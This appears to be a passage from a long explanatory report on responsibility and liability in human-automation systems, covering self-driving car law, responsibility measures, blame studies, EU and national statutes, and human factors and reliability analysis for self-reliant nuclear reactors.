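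The best argument for relieving the operator is that somebody else can do more about the next accident. A driver who avoids a crash protects one car on one day, but a manufacturer that corrects the underlying fault protects every car with the same software. Nuclear law already works this way. International conventions make the company that runs a plant pay for damage outside it, even if an employee or a supplier made the mistake, so victims don't have to prove who was at fault. (American rules require somebody to be responsible for a self-reliant plant at all times, but that is an assigned duty, not a bill for damages.)

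Relieving drivers of liability can also create bad incentives. If a manufacturer pays only for crashes that happen while its automation is driving, it gains by handing control back a second before impact. The law therefore has to specify how much warning a driver must get before becoming liable again.

One argument for keeping the operator liable is that operators control things a manufacturer can't see, such as whether they slept last night or switched on the automation in heavy snow. Liability may also remind operators that they are responsible. *Check the box!*, a paper on software that helps to select job applicants, describes how people can come to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with automation, as they do when they share one with colleagues.

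Liability encourages care only when care reduces the risk enough to be worth the effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching an automated car closely for an hour lowers the chance of a £2 million accident by one in 10 million. The expected saving is 20 pence, so even a driver who would have to pay the full amount has little financial reason to watch. If cleaning the cameras before a trip lowers the chance by one in 100,000, the expected saving is £20 for a minute's work. Making drivers liable for dirty cameras would therefore probably prevent accidents, while making them liable for every lapse of attention would mostly punish drivers who were unlucky. Insurance would further weaken the incentive to watch.

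A legislature can therefore divide the liability instead of choosing one remedy for the whole job. To divide it sensibly, the legislature needs some idea of how much influence the operator has.

### Measuring the operator's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on that influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty in the outcome that the automation does not account for:

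responsibility = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Z is the action the person and the machine end up taking together. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows what the automation has done. H(Z | automation) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows everything the automation measured, concluded and chose. The share is 0 if the automation determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

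Take a machine that recommends action half the time and a person who follows its recommendation, whichever it is, 95% of the time. The person then acts in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict the person's choice with 95% confidence, which leaves

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits

The person's share is therefore about 0.29. That is much more than the 5% of cases where the person disagrees, because even occasional disagreement makes every case somewhat uncertain.

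The share also depends on how often the machine recommends action. If it does so in only 1% of cases and the person still goes against its advice 5% of the time, the share rises to about 0.89, and about 84% of the actions come from the person acting against advice. A figure such as "operators follow the system 95% of the time" is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator has final authority and can reverse any classification. But if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share of causal responsibility falls below 20%, because a rational operator will usually defer to the machine.

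In the model, a weapon that waits for approval is equivalent to one that fires unless the operator stops it, because both give the operator the same information and the same choice. This is true only because the model leaves out time. If the operator responded too slowly, the first weapon would not fire and the second would.

### Does a random deviation count?

Suppose the machine in the worked case is right 95% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. One operator spots every error and goes against the advice only then. Another rolls a 20-sided die and does the opposite of the advice whenever it shows a one. Both operators have a score of 0.29, although the first raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 100% and the second lowers it to 90.5%.

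The formula can't separate them because it doesn't account for whether a decision was correct. It also assumes that the combined system has no internal noise, so all unexplained variation, including a slip of the finger, counts as the person's contribution.

The result is defensible as a measure of causal influence, because the operator with the die does cause the extra errors. But a high score can't justify praise or blame, and it doesn't show that human control is worth having. Douer and Meyer suggest using the measure to assess whether control is "meaningful", on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. On that premise, a score above zero is necessary for meaningful control, but the example of the operator with the die shows that it isn't sufficient.

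A low score can mislead in the other direction. If an operator rejects only one recommendation in 10,000, the score in the same example is about 0.0015, even if each rejection prevents a disaster, because the measure weights cases by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. An operator who checks every recommendation independently and always agrees scores zero.

The measure is also an average over many future cases, which suits a designer comparing two systems better than a court examining one accident. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's earlier formula applies to a single event and gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's action decisive. Suppose three supervisors could have stopped a machine, but stopping it took two of them and none pressed the button. Each supervisor's press would have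 mattered only if one other had also pressed, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half. But the formula doesn't account for whether any of them had time to press.

### What people contribute and what they feel

The theoretical scores assume that people know how good the automation is and use it perfectly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how far real behaviour departs from these assumptions. Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was defective. Half had an easy task, and the others had a hard one because the good and bad items looked much alike. Everyone worked with two automatic aids in turn, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%.

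| Person's task | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Own contribution, as rated from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model did well except when the person was much worse than the aid. Those students should have left nearly everything to the aid, but they kept almost half of the influence. Their high share of causal responsibility was a sign of interference, because they would have done better by always following the aid.

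The four conditions ranked in the same order by rating as by measured share. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution quite accurately. People did sense when their contribution was larger or smaller, but the matching order doesn't show that they knew its size, because a rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't be converted into a percentage. A statistical analysis also suggested that the ratings depended more on how good people thought the aid was than on what they had actually contributed.

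Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the hard task with 30 pairs of students, in which one student worked while the other watched from behind. Operators and observers gave broadly similar assessments, but operators tended to blame bad results on the system more than on their own limits, and observers did not allow enough for the system's capabilities when they judged the operator.

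In the factory control room studied in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), managers also held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure of responsibility justified. The study was a proof of concept, and its method is hard to use where only a few people do a given job. A manager who has seen the measure might still hesitate before disciplining an operator who followed a system that was usually right.

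### When nobody seems responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. People are normally responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The maker of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do after training, and the user can't control it from moment to moment. If neither meets these conditions, it seems unfair to hold either responsible, and there may be no one else who is. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

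Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives an example of a crash in which nobody was obviously careless. A self-driving car turns down a street where trees cast stripes of shade, and a small child runs out. The flickering light delays detection by a few seconds. The car alerts its occupant to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and it hits the child.

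Porter accepts that people may lack both control and knowledge at the moment of harm, but she argues that responsibility can be traced back to the decision to delegate the driving to a machine. The person who uses the car and those who designed and approved it share that decision. The harm is attributable to all of them, in the sense that others may properly ask them to account for it. They do not necessarily deserve blame, but Porter would blame them if they were negligent, if they assessed the risk without considering moral values, or if the purpose did not justify exposing other people to it.

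The dispute is about whether knowingly accepting a general risk makes someone responsible for a particular harm they did not foresee. It fairly clearly does for a manufacturer, because it chose the tests and knew it would not foresee every failure. The case against the car's occupant is weaker, because she relied on a regulator's approval and had no way to check how well the sensors worked in shade.

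Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, reject the search for a single responsible party. Drawing on an example from child psychiatry, they argue that responsibility arises from whole networks of people, devices and institutions and doesn't belong to any one of them. This describes complicated systems well and might help an investigator notice an overlooked contributing factor, but it is less useful to an injured person, who needs a specific party to sue.

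A legislature can make a company legally liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen, without first settling whether the company was morally at fault. Legislatures often do this for dangerous products.

### Operators as crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame for a failure can fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

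The best-known case on the road is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the street. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case fits Elish's description only in part. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so this operator had some control. But the agency also criticised Uber's safety management and its failure to guard against inattention. Uber had chosen to rely on one person watching a car that nearly always drove correctly, a task people are known to do badly. Holding the driver responsible was reasonable, but the fact that only the driver faced criminal charges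 is harder to defend.

### How people assign blame

Psychologists have tested whether the public shares these intuitions, mostly by having people read about imaginary accidents. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people about a car that had driven itself for a long time, met a situation it couldn't handle and demanded that the driver take over at once. The driver failed, and the car crashed. In some versions the driver had been watching the road, and in others reading the news, choosing a podcast or daydreaming.

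Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to respond, but their ratings of that ability were almost unrelated to how much they blamed the driver. On a 100-point scale, they held the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the car about 65 points less. They blamed a driver who had paid attention throughout only about 10 points less than a distracted one.

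Blaming the driver who chose to read the news is defensible, because that driver was at fault for losing the ability to respond. This reasoning is less convincing for the driver whose mind wandered, whom participants blamed about as much, and it doesn't explain why they blamed the attentive driver.

Blame seems to depend more on whether an override existed than on whether anyone could have used it. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which people shifted the blame to the vehicle or its maker when the car had no wheel, pedals or switch for intervening. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that adding a manual mode led people to blame the human more, even if the human lacked the time or ability to use it.

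ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes one of these experiments, in which 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the injury and thought more about what the human could have done differently. Both were associated with more blame. Yet Arnestad and colleagues also found that people wanted a manual mode even when the automation performed better and the extra control cost more.

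This gives manufacturers a worrying incentive to fit an override that no driver could use in time, since it would reduce their share of the blame and customers would welcome it. The driver would then be in a version of the double bind that Woods and colleagues described, with just enough authority to appear responsible for an accident they could not have prevented.

In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which a human and a car shared the driving. One was the main driver and the other could override, as Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a ‘driverless’ car* explains. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. But *Who’s to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found across three studies with 628 participants that blame went to whichever party had broken a rule, whether human or machine. Blaming one also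 reduced the blame for the other.

These findings are compatible if the cases differ in whether one party is clearly at fault. People blame the party that broke a rule when only one did, but when both fail, they seem to expect more of the human.

People can also assign more responsibility to a machine when it is described as more involved in a decision. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment in which 300 people read about a legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the average rating of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the average rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios also gave the human less authority as the AI's part grew, so the result doesn't show which change affected the ratings.

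These judgements all come from readers with no stake in the outcome. Jurors hear days of evidence and follow a judge's instructions, so they may do better. But a legislature that leaves the matter to juries risks the mere presence of a steering wheel swaying them.

### What the law requires, and who pays

European lawmakers have begun to settle these questions by statute.

| Law | What it expects of a person | Who pays an injured person |
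|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (United Kingdom) | The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and take over when the car demands it | The vehicle's insurer, under an earlier Act |
| Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 (Germany) | A technical supervisor must assess manoeuvres and switch off the automation when the vehicle signals a need | The vehicle's keeper, through compulsory insurance |
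| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic | A driver must control the vehicle, unless an automated system meets national rules | Left to national law |
| AI Act, Article 14 (European Union) | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Left to other laws |

British law comes closest to relieving the operator of responsibility. It counts a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it, ready to intervene immediately. The person in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The company that obtained the car's authorisation answers to the regulator instead, and can be fined or lose the authorisation.

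The user-in-charge keeps the duties a person can still perform, such as insuring the car and staying sober enough to take over. If the car issues a takeover demand, it has to leave enough time to respond, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to escape responsibility by handing back control at the last moment.

Compensation is handled separately under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove a software fault. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested the immunity.

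Germany, by contrast, requires a vehicle with no driver to have a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can remotely switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, because most of the duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself in a safe state. German law gives the automation final safety authority over the supervisor's instructions, although the supervisor can always switch it off. The same rule would have helped in Austin if the car still detected the danger after receiving the wrong answer.

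The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without fault, up to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries in one accident. The keeper's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. A careless supervisor can still be liable under ordinary law, but isn't the victim's main source of compensation.

Both countries had to fit their laws to the Vienna Convention, a 1968 treaty that requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. Amendments in force since 2016 allow systems that help with driving if they meet international technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A further article, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while an automated system is driving, if the system complies with national technical and traffic law. This article applies only within the country whose law permits the system.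 The treaty leaves each country to decide who answers for the automation.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-trust them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies that break these rules face fines.

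The EU AI Act can require a company to provide a competent overseer and a stop button, but it can't make the overseer notice a rare failure in time. If courts treat the formal power to stop a system as proof that the overseer controlled it, Article 14 could create the moral crumple zones that Elish described. The article requires this power only where "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room to limit an override that would do more harm than good.

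An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws cover. Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement, doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft because they have their own approval rules. The Act doesn't provide compensation, so victims have to rely on national law and on a revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

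### Certifying the machine instead of controlling it

Mary Cummings, whose experiments on supervising several unmanned aircraft appear above, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate about such weapons should focus on "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. Before deployment, people would use rigorous tests to decide whether a weapon could do a given task well enough to be trusted with it, and they would not have to approve each shot.

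The proposal suits human abilities, because a certifier may have months to examine evidence, ask for another test or consult a colleague, while an operator may have seconds. It also places responsibility with those who decide to delegate, in line with Porter's argument. On the ResQu measure, an operator who can't affect an individual decision has a zero share of responsibility. Certification would make visible the contribution of the people who chose the machine's limits and approved its use, which the measure leaves out.

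The main weakness of certification is that people can't test for a situation nobody has imagined. A certifier also works far from the consequences, often on a committee whose members may each feel only slightly responsible. And a certificate may no longer be good evidence of safety after a software update or a move to a snowier city.

An authority could manage some of this by requiring one named person to sign each approval and state the conditions it covers, and by requiring new tests after a significant update. It would also need reports of failures in service and the power to suspend approval quickly. The British Act already lets the government suspend an authorisation. The objections are stronger for weapons, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on who is near the target that day, which no earlier test can establish. Cars and reactors raise that problem less often, because their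 designers can specify in advance most of what counts as safe.

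## How the analysis of human tasks changes

Certifying a machine in advance, as Cummings proposed, requires evidence about what its operators, technicians and programmers can do to it. Gathering that evidence is human factors work, but engineers disagree about how much of this work remains when a safety analysis does not rely on operator action.

Some expect the analysis of human tasks to shrink. Most of a conventional human factors programme exists to show that a crew can do what the safety analysis assumes, and here the safety analysis assumes nothing of the crew. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), which explains to the agency's reviewers how to fit a review to a particular plant, partly accepts this view. It warns them that an application for a plant with generally licensed operators may include no human factors analyses to support those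 positions.

Others want to keep the analysis of human tasks as it is. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) supports Part 53 but argues that regulators should maintain the current human factors rules as a minimum. HFES members have a professional stake in this work, but the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) gives a reason for similar caution. Its *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) observes that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption that passive safety and more automation will let small reactors run with fewer operators.

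The work also moves to other people and to earlier stages. If air cools a reactor passively, somebody still has to keep the air ducts clear, and the best time to prevent a blockage is when the ducts are being designed. The NRC expects human work in advanced reactors to shift in this way, from performing safety functions to testing and inspecting passive and automatic systems to make sure they are ready.

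These answers partly measure different things. The number of emergency tasks can fall while legal requirements stay the same and the number of ways to disable the protection rises.

### From lists to methods

Function allocation largely determines how much human work is left to analyse. In a 1951 study of air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, making deductions and doing many things at once. Fitts and his colleagues also listed storing large amounts of information for a long time as a human strength, which shows how quickly such comparisons can become outdated.

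The list's more lasting weakness is that knowing whether a person or a machine is better at a task doesn't settle which should do it. A person may have better judgement than a computer but no time to use it. In a method the NRC published in 1983, designers instead began by establishing whether automation was mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it was achievable. Few functions met both conditions, so designers still had to divide most functions between people and machines.

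Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at the NRC looked for better methods in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. They screened the titles of 8,729 publications and ended up with 123, including some added from reference lists. About 39% of the final set described qualitative methods, which classify ways of dividing the work without measuring how well they perform. Another 24% described quantitative methods, and 27% described methods that mixed the two. Quantitative methods appeared about five years later than qualitative ones, but the difference was not statistically meaningful.

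Some quantitative methods apply to adaptive automation. Dickerson and colleagues describe one in which a person and a robot assemble a device together. The robot takes on more tasks if the person slows down or makes too many errors, and gives them back when the person's performance improves.

Of the 123 publications, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop. Most recommended moderate automation, in which the computer acts after a person approves or has had a chance to intervene, and nearly all reserved high-risk decisions for people. Dickerson and colleagues see the influence of Fitts's list in this consensus. The consensus is weak evidence about a plant that needs no human decisions in an accident, because studies of how to keep people in the loop usually start from systems that need people there. The review also excluded research on driving, the setting in which Inagaki and Sheridan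 made their case for machine authority.

Dickerson and colleagues found that the qualitative methods did not clearly accommodate a mixture of people, software, passive features and inherent characteristics. A passive feature, such as an elevated tank that drains by gravity, uses natural forces, but people still build and maintain it. An inherent characteristic eliminates a hazard through the basic choice of materials or physics. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire.

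They illustrate the mixture with a burst steam generator tube that lets radioactive water leak into the steam system. The reactor shuts down automatically, with the operator as a backup. The operator then isolates the damaged generator by closing valves and redirecting water, and natural circulation cools the core. They call natural circulation an inherent characteristic here, but by their own definition it is a passive feature. The difference affects how much human work remains, because a technician can leave a valve in a cooling loop closed but can't switch off an inherent characteristic such as thermal expansion.

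One proposed remedy is to list every necessary action before allocating any of them to people, software, or active and passive features, and also to trace how an error in design or maintenance could spread through the plant. Tracing errors is the more useful part for a self-reliant plant. Reallocating tasks during operation makes sense for people and software, but an operator cannot take over from a passive feature such as natural circulation.

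### What the rule requires

Part 53 requires function allocation. Three paragraphs of section 53.730 (eCFR) apply to anyone who seeks or holds a licence to operate a plant, whether or not the plant's safety analysis credits an operator.

Paragraph (a) requires "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles" wherever people are expected to perform safety or emergency functions or help keep those functions available. This includes maintenance, so a plant whose operators have no emergency tasks must still apply the principles to places such as the space where a technician inspects a cooling duct. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, an American Nuclear Society article, describes the new rules as reaffirming the importance of human factors engineering and building on principles that date from the aftermath of Three Mile Island.

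Paragraph (c) requires a concept of operations, which describes how people and automation will run the plant. It covers the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, and staffing and training. It also covers normal operation, emergencies, maintenance and modifications, and tests and inspections.

Paragraph (d) requires two linked analyses. A functional requirements analysis shows how the plant will satisfy its safety functions, such as removing heat. A function allocation then describes how those functions will go to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent characteristics. Each choice leaves people with a different job, as these invented ways of keeping fuel cool after a shutdown show:

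| What keeps the fuel cool | Example | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Human action | An operator opens a water valve | Opening it in time |
| Automation | A computer opens the valve | The computer's settings and updates |
| Active feature | An electric pump circulates water | Testing the pump and maintaining its power supply |
| Passive feature | Warm air rises through ducts and draws in cool air | Keeping the ducts clear |
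| Inherent characteristic | The core makes too little heat to damage its fuel | Loading the fuel the designer specified |

eCFR's *Design requirements* applies the same duties to the design itself. A designer must evaluate how the design and human actions will together meet the safety requirements, and must use the result to shape the design and the concept of operations. A company seeking approval for a standard design must also describe the role of personnel, perhaps years before any owner hires an operator. These requirements support the view that the analysis of human tasks moves to an earlier stage.

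### A review that fits the plant

The NRC designed its usual human factors review for large water-cooled reactors. For smaller designs, *Development of HFE Review Guidance for Advanced Reactors* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2021) proposed that reviewers tailor a plan to each plant and treat the existing guidance as optional. This proposal became the basis of the NRC's five-step 2026 guidance.

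Two hypothetical reactors show how the steps work. In the valve reactor, an operator must open a valve within an hour of losing normal cooling, or the fuel will overheat. In the duct reactor, air rising through ducts around the reactor vessel removes the heat, and its designer claims that nobody has to act.

The reviewer starts with *characterisation*, which means cataloguing the concept of operations, the safety analyses, the human actions important to safety and the applicant's human factors work. For the valve reactor, the catalogue includes the time limit, the valve's location and the conditions an operator would meet there. For the duct reactor, it includes the analyses supporting the designer's claim and the arrangements for inspecting the ducts.

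In *targeting*, the reviewer chooses which parts of the plant to examine based on their risk importance, safety significance and uncertainty. The reviewer also examines every request for an exemption from the rules. The valve is an obvious target. The ducts deserve attention because a new passive system has little operating history and is harder to test than a pump. The NRC also suggests considering the duties of generally licensed operators, which include declaring emergencies, overseeing maintenance and judging whether equipment is fit for service.

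In *screening*, the reviewer selects which of the applicant's human factors activities to review for each target. Function allocation, the staffing plan and the treatment of important human actions belong in every review of an operating or combined licence unless the rules behind them don't apply. Important human actions are those that the safety analysis credits, that defence in depth needs or that strongly affect risk. If an applicant says it has no important human actions, the reviewer must still check that the applicant used sound methods to reach that conclusion.

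In *grading*, the reviewer picks the standards to apply. An established standard might cover the valve reactor's computerised emergency procedure, but for duct inspections the reviewer may have to adapt one from another industry.

*Assembling the plan* means choosing enough of these items to support a safety decision, then deciding on the methods, staff and dates. For the valve reactor, reviewers would probably attend trials in which crews try to open the valve in time. For the duct reactor, they might need only documents and an inspection of the ducts.

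The NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 3*, the older review guidance, divides a human factors programme into twelve activities. Applicants don't have to carry out every one, but the list is a useful way to compare the two reactors:

| Activity | Valve reactor | Duct reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Programme management | Full programme | Smaller programme |
| Operating experience | Similar emergency actions elsewhere | Blocked ducts, including in other industries |
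| Function allocation | Required | Required, and central to the safety claim |
| Task analysis | Covers every minute of the valve task | Emergency part drops out; duct work remains |
| Staffing | Human factors analyses must support the numbers | Plan required, but not those supporting analyses |
| Important human actions | Opening the valve | Check of the claim that there are none |
| Interface design | Includes the alarm and valve control | Emergency controls mostly drop out; monitoring and shutdown remain |
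| Procedures | Include the valve task | Valve-type emergency steps drop out |
| Training | Includes practice against the clock | That practice drops out |
| Verification and validation | Timed trials with crews | Timed trials drop out |
| Design implementation | Check that the finished plant matches the design | Same check, with more attention to the ducts |
| Human performance monitoring | Check that crews can still meet the limit | Track errors in maintenance and testing |

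The duct reactor needs much less human factors work, mainly because it needs less task analysis, training and validation for emergencies, which take a lot of effort. But none of the twelve activities becomes wholly irrelevant. The example therefore supports both the expectation that the total work will shrink and the expectation that the remaining work will concern different people.

The process relies heavily on the reviewer's judgement, so two reviewers might choose different targets for the same plant. It also reduces scrutiny of a design partly on the basis of the applicant's claims. The compulsory check on important human actions is the main protection against a mistaken claim, and reviewers should be reluctant to shorten it.

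### Human reliability before the accident

Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for identifying human errors in a system and estimating their probability. Analysts usually separate errors made before an accident, errors that start one, and errors in responding to it. If no human response is necessary, the first two types become more important.

For the valve reactor, the analyst mainly estimates the chance that the crew fails to act. Suppose an alarm sounds five minutes after cooling stops, and reaching and opening the valve takes 15 minutes. The crew then has 40 minutes to work out what is wrong. If they have a 0.1% chance of not working it out in time and a 0.2% chance of then failing to open the valve correctly, the action fails about 0.3% of the time.

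The duct reactor has no such action, but workers could have blocked its cooling weeks before an emergency. At Three Mile Island, valves on both emergency feedwater lines were shut when the accident began, probably because workers had left them that way after a test two days earlier. The operators took eight minutes to notice. The presidential commission concluded that this delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion. A similar mistake led to the deaths of all 70 people aboard a Boeing 757 in Peru in 1996. Ground staff had cleaned the plane and left tape over the openings that sense outside air pressure, so the pilots received false height and speed readings at night over the sea.

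For an error like this, the analyst needs to know how long it lasts as well as how often people make it. If workers leave protection disabled after a fraction *p* of jobs, the jobs are *T* days apart, and an error lasts *D* days on average before somebody finds it, then

share of time without protection ≈ *p* × *D*/*T*

Suppose workers cover the ducts for maintenance every 90 days and forget to remove the covers after one job in 1,000. These numbers are invented, like the others in the example.

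| How people find the covers | Average time undetected | Share of time without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| At the next maintenance job | 90 days | 0.1% |
| At an inspection next day that catches 90% of errors, or else at the next job | 9.9 days | 0.011% |
| From an airflow alarm within an hour | 1 hour | 0.00005% |

An alarm helps far more here than further training that halves how often workers forget to remove a cover. An airflow sensor that prevents the reactor from starting would be better still, provided that nobody can fit the covers while the reactor is running. Without such a sensor, the duct reactor might not qualify as self-reliant, because forgetting to remove a cover is a credible error.

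Redundancy helps less than it seems to if one person works on both copies. Suppose that the designer adds a second set of ducts, either of which can cool the reactor. If the errors were independent, workers would forget both sets of covers in one job in a million. But somebody who forgets one cover is likely to forget the other for the same reason. In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann offered formulas for such cases. Where the second error depends strongly on the first, its probability rises from *p* to

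(1 + *p*)/2

The chance of forgetting both is then about 0.001 × 0.5, or one in 2,000, so the second set of ducts has only halved the risk. Maintaining the two sets on different days with different crews would help to reduce it further.

A central software update can spread one person's mistake to many plants. If technicians at 20 plants each have a one in 1,000 chance of entering a wrong temperature limit, the expected number of affected plants is 0.02. If one engineer with the same error rate sends the limit to all 20 plants, the expected number is still 0.02, but a mistake affects every plant at once. But a good test can catch the mistake before any plant receives the update. The analyst should therefore study the person who writes and approves the update, even if that person never visits a reactor.

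### Which actions are important

Analysts often judge an action's importance by how many times higher the risk would be if people always got it wrong. This measure can give a surprising result. Suppose that two reactors lose normal cooling equally often, and that each one's backup equipment then fails on its own 0.001% of the time. The operator of the valve reactor fails in 0.3% of cases. With next-day inspection, the duct reactor's covers block its cooling 0.011% of the time.

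The duct reactor is about 25 times safer overall than the valve reactor. But its accident rate would rise about 8,300-fold if the ducts were permanently blocked, while the valve reactor's would rise about 330-fold if the operator never opened the valve. By this measure, the most important human task is keeping covers off the ducts, even though the duct reactor needs no human action during an accident. The measure shows how much safety depends on that task, not how much risk the covers currently pose, so an analyst should also report the absolute risk.

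An analyst also has to consider people who disable protection on purpose because they misunderstand the situation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. The analyst won't find such errors by listing the steps in an emergency procedure and estimating the chance that each will be omitted. A better approach is to start with each protective feature and ask what would defeat it, who has the access to do that, and what might make doing so seem reasonable. Dickerson and colleagues cite a similar suggestion from NRC staff, who want function allocation to test how well a design withstands failures of human performance.

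The probabilities for these errors will be hard to establish. Much of the evidence on nuclear operators comes from simulators, where researchers can watch a crew respond to an emergency. Even there, different methods gave noticeably different predictions of how crews would perform in a study at Halden in the late 2000s. Idaho National Laboratory's HUNTER program can simulate large numbers of operators, but a model of people following control-room procedures can't be used to estimate how often a contractor forgets a duct cover. SSM's report, the first of two towards a classification of human errors for small reactors, identifies the likely tasks from literature and interviews with experts. It is sensible to start there, because error probabilities for undefined tasks would give false precision.

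### People and software in the same diagram

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe actions without estimating how likely they are. Its basic unit is a controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation. A controller issues commands, receives feedback and acts on a model of what it controls. An accident can happen when that model is wrong, even if no component has failed.

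The analyst first defines the losses and hazards to avoid, then draws who or what controls what. Next comes a search for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and finally for the reasons a controller might issue them. For the duct reactor, the hazard is that the ducts are blocked while the reactor is producing heat. Part of the third step might look like this:

| How a command can be unsafe | Protection computer: shut down | Technician: cover the ducts |
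|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't issue it | The reactor runs on with blocked ducts | Debris falls into the ducts during the work |
| The controller issues it in the wrong situation | An unnecessary shutdown leaves a town without heat | The cover blocks the air while the reactor is running |
| The timing or order is wrong | The shutdown comes after the fuel has overheated | The cover goes on before the fuel has cooled enough |
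| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer permits a restart while the ducts are still blocked | The cover stays on after the work ends |

The analyst then looks for explanations. The technician might leave the cover on because a work order closes automatically when somebody uploads an inspection photograph, which makes the job look finished. The computer might permit a restart because it measures temperature but not airflow, and a cold reactor has a normal temperature. Neither case involves a malfunction. Requiring airflow before a restart would address both problems.

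The method works well for disputes over final authority because its diagram shows where two controllers can issue conflicting commands. A diagram of the airspace over Lake Constance would have shown a human controller and a collision avoidance system directing the same crew, with no feedback from the system to the controller.

But STPA doesn't rank the dangers it finds, so an unlikely inconvenience may take up as much space in a long list as a likely disaster. It also covers only the people in the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the contractor who paints the ducts, nobody will examine what the contractor might do. An analyst could use STPA to find the errors and human reliability analysis to estimate how likely the most serious ones are, where usable data exist.

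### Where guidance is missing

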